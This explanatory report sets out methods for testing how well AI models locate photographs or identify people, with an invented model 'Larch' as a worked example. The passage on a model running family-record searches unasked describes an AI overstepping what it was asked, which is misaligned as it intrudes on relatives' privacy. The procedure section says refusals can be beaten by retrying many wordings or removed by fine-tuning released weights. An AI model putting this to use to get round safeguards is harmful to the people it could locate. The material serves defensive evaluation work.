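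Reading records reveals a behaviour only if the model writes it down and does it often enough for it to turn up. Suppose a model makes an unrequested deduction about a person in one of every 1,000 conversations. Someone who reads 200 conversations has an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of seeing none. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, they would need to read about 3,000.

Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write a new final reply to each. It then automatically labelled these replies for safety-relevant behaviour. A developer could add a label for replies that include any fact about a person or place that the user neither stated nor asked for.

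This approach uses realistic requests that no tester would have invented. But removing identifying details to protect users may also remove the clues a model would have used. Rewriting only the last reply also misses deductions that a model builds up over a long conversation. Neither the software nor a human reader can detect a deduction that the model makes but doesn't mention.

### Asking the model whom it knows

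A simple way to screen people for risk is to ask the model how familiar it is with them. Of the texts for which Desai and colleagues collected these ratings, 45% were by writers whom Opus rated at least 1.5 out of 3, and those texts produced about 90% of its correct answers. For Argon, the corresponding figures were 30% and 79%.

The ratings can help decide where to run an expensive test, but they are a poor reason to skip one, because they miss some people a model can name. At maximum effort, Fable named the user behind 8% of comments by accounts it had rated unfamiliar, so a threshold that works at one effort setting may fail at another. The ratings also don't cover photographs, or attributes that a model can deduce about a stranger.

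### A full procedure for an invented model

This example shows how a developer could combine these methods. The model, called Larch, and all the numbers are invented. Suppose experts probing Larch have found that it recognises ordinary streets surprisingly well, and the developer wants to know how often it can locate a photograph to within 1 km.

Ten of the developer's employees, who have not seen any results, first write down their forecasts of the best score the testers will reach in four weeks. Their median forecast is 25%, with an 80% range of 18% to 33%. The developer also decides in advance that it will add safeguards if Larch locates more than 30% of all the photographs, or more than 20% of those taken at somebody's home. Setting these thresholds before testing makes it harder to explain away a high score.

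Paid volunteers then supply 800 photographs that have never been online, along with the exact location of each. The photographs show ordinary residential streets and rooms as well as landmarks. The testers use 200 to develop the set-up, keep 400 for the final test, and lock away 200 for later.

They improve the set-up step by step, keeping each change that helps.

| Change to the set-up | Located within 1 km (of 200) | Share |
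|---|---|---|
| Short question, version for release | 36 | 18% |
| Detailed prompt | 46 | 23% |
| Maximum thinking time | 56 | 28% |
| Image tools and web search | 68 | 34% |
| Several rounds of checking | 72 | 36% |
| Version trained not to refuse | 82 | 41% |
| Extra training on geolocation | 84 | 42% |
| New prompts and tools from a second team | 83 | 41.5% |

The last two changes make almost no difference, so the testers stop and use the set-up that scored 42%. They can't be sure that the score has really levelled off. If a change makes b photographs newly right and c newly wrong, out of n, then:

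gain = (b − c) / n

standard error ≈ √(b + c) / n

After the extra training, the model correctly answered 12 photographs it had previously got wrong, but missed 10 it had previously got right. The gain is 1 point, with a standard error of 2.3 points, so a true gain of 5 points is still possible. Fable's results at medium effort are another reason not to stop after one disappointing step. It is safer to stop only after several different kinds of change have failed to improve the score, and to always include the highest setting available among them.

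Larch locates 156 of the 400 new photographs, or 39%. A score slightly below the 42% on the first group was expected, because the set-up was chosen for doing best on that group. The result is 14 points above the median forecast and outside the forecasters' range. When the developer asks the forecasters why, most say they had judged Larch by trying it in a chat window with a short question, and Larch did score low when used that way.

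The developer also has people locate 100 of these photographs, with half an hour for each. Four different people try each one.

| Who located the photographs | Within 1 km (of 100) | Confident but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Novices without Larch | 5 | 12 |
| Novices with Larch | 38 | 22 |
| Professional investigators without Larch | 45 | 3 |
| Professional investigators with Larch | 58 | 6 |

Novices with Larch find over seven times as many places as novices working alone, though they still do worse than investigators without it. If the developer had compared Larch only with professionals, it might have been reassured, but somebody trying to find a former partner is far more likely to be a novice than an investigator. The last column also matters because wrong answers can send such a person to a stranger's door.

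In the final test, Larch located 24 of the 100 photographs that volunteers had taken at home, so it exceeds both limits. The developer trains Larch to decline requests to find where a private person lives, while still helping with public places. The developer also monitors for accounts that upload many pictures of the same person, and gives verified investigators fuller access.

These safeguards need their own test, on the version the public will get. If Larch refused 90% of attempts to persuade it to answer, and each attempt were independent, a user who tried ten wordings would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one answer. So the monitoring has to catch repeated attempts. If the developer wanted to release Larch's weights, it could not rely on the refusals, because others could remove them with further training.

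After release, the developer uses the 200 remaining photographs to compare each new version with the old one. A newer version isn't always better, as GPT-5's results in the Bellingcat test republished by GIJN show. The developer should also retest Larch itself when somebody publishes a better prompt or tool. If a new search tool raises Larch's score from 39% to 47%, the danger has grown even though the model hasn't changed.

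### Consent, realistic data and cost

Larch's volunteers agreed to let a model try to find their homes. Most people in existing tests gave no such consent, and requiring it makes data much harder to get. Only six people volunteered private reviews for Desai and colleagues' study. Without the much larger ICML set, which the University of Maryland's review board approved for use, the evidence on unpublished reviews would rest on those six people. Volunteers may also differ from people with more to hide, whom a safety test most needs to represent.

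A review board can weigh the risk to people whom researchers can't practically ask for consent, but its approval isn't the same as consent. As further precautions, the researchers sent model providers only the text of each review, scored the answers on their own computers, and published neither the reviews nor the names the models had guessed. They ran DeepSeek's model only on services that store no data, and told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publication.

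Storing no data is particularly important here because removing the name from a document, which normally protects its author, often doesn't stop a model from working out who wrote it. Anybody who obtained the reviews could have run the same prompt.

Consent also has to cover what a model may do unasked. Two models searched family records for the surname of a Twitter user's grandmother, so their searches also concerned the user's relatives. A tester who expects a model only to guess a city may end up investigating a family. Blocking outside searches prevents this but makes the test less realistic.

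Using invented people avoids most of these problems, but Anthropic considered the posts it generated for its account-linking test realistic enough only for comparing models. A developer could check whether they are good enough even for that by running the same models on a small set of real accounts whose owners consent. If the models rank differently on the real accounts, the synthetic test isn't a good substitute.

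Computing is often cheap. Checking 1,000 documents for AI writing with Sol costs $27. The strongest models cost more at high effort, so Desai and colleagues ran Fable on only 860 of some 36,000 documents in that part of their study. To save money, they also used Claude Code for the test of thinking time, despite its higher refusal rate. Budget limits can therefore lower the measured ability of the models that most need testing.

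People's time is usually the larger expense. Larch's human comparison takes 200 hours, half from professional investigators at $80 an hour and half from novices at $20, so it would cost $10,000. The 800 photographs, at $10 each, would add $8,000. The $18,000 total would be a lot for many academic groups but very little for a company developing a leading model.

### What developers published in 2026

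The main capability tests in developers' 2026 safety documents still concern dangers other than locating or identifying people. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and serious misalignment as the areas tested under its scaling policy, the company's framework for severe risks. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity, and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra begins with cybersecurity, where the model was the company's first to reach the "Critical" level.

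Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 mentions an updated "tracking and surveillance suite" that tests the model over several turns. The card lists this suite under safeguards and harmlessness, so the suite measures how Sonnet 5 responds to tracking and surveillance requests, not what it could deduce.

The same card shows that developers can measure an ability they didn't aim for. Anthropic writes that Sonnet 5's cybersecurity skills probably emerged from its general abilities rather than from targeted training, but it still reports four cybersecurity tests in detail. Cybersecurity was on Anthropic's list of serious risks, which seems to have mattered more than whether the ability was intended.

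Developers may run tests they don't publish, and a framework for severe risks doesn't have to cover every harm. But at least one company, Anthropic, now has suitable tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July, and seven weeks later it published the model's scores for locating photographs and Twitter users. For its next model, Anthropic could run the same tests before release and include the results in the system card.
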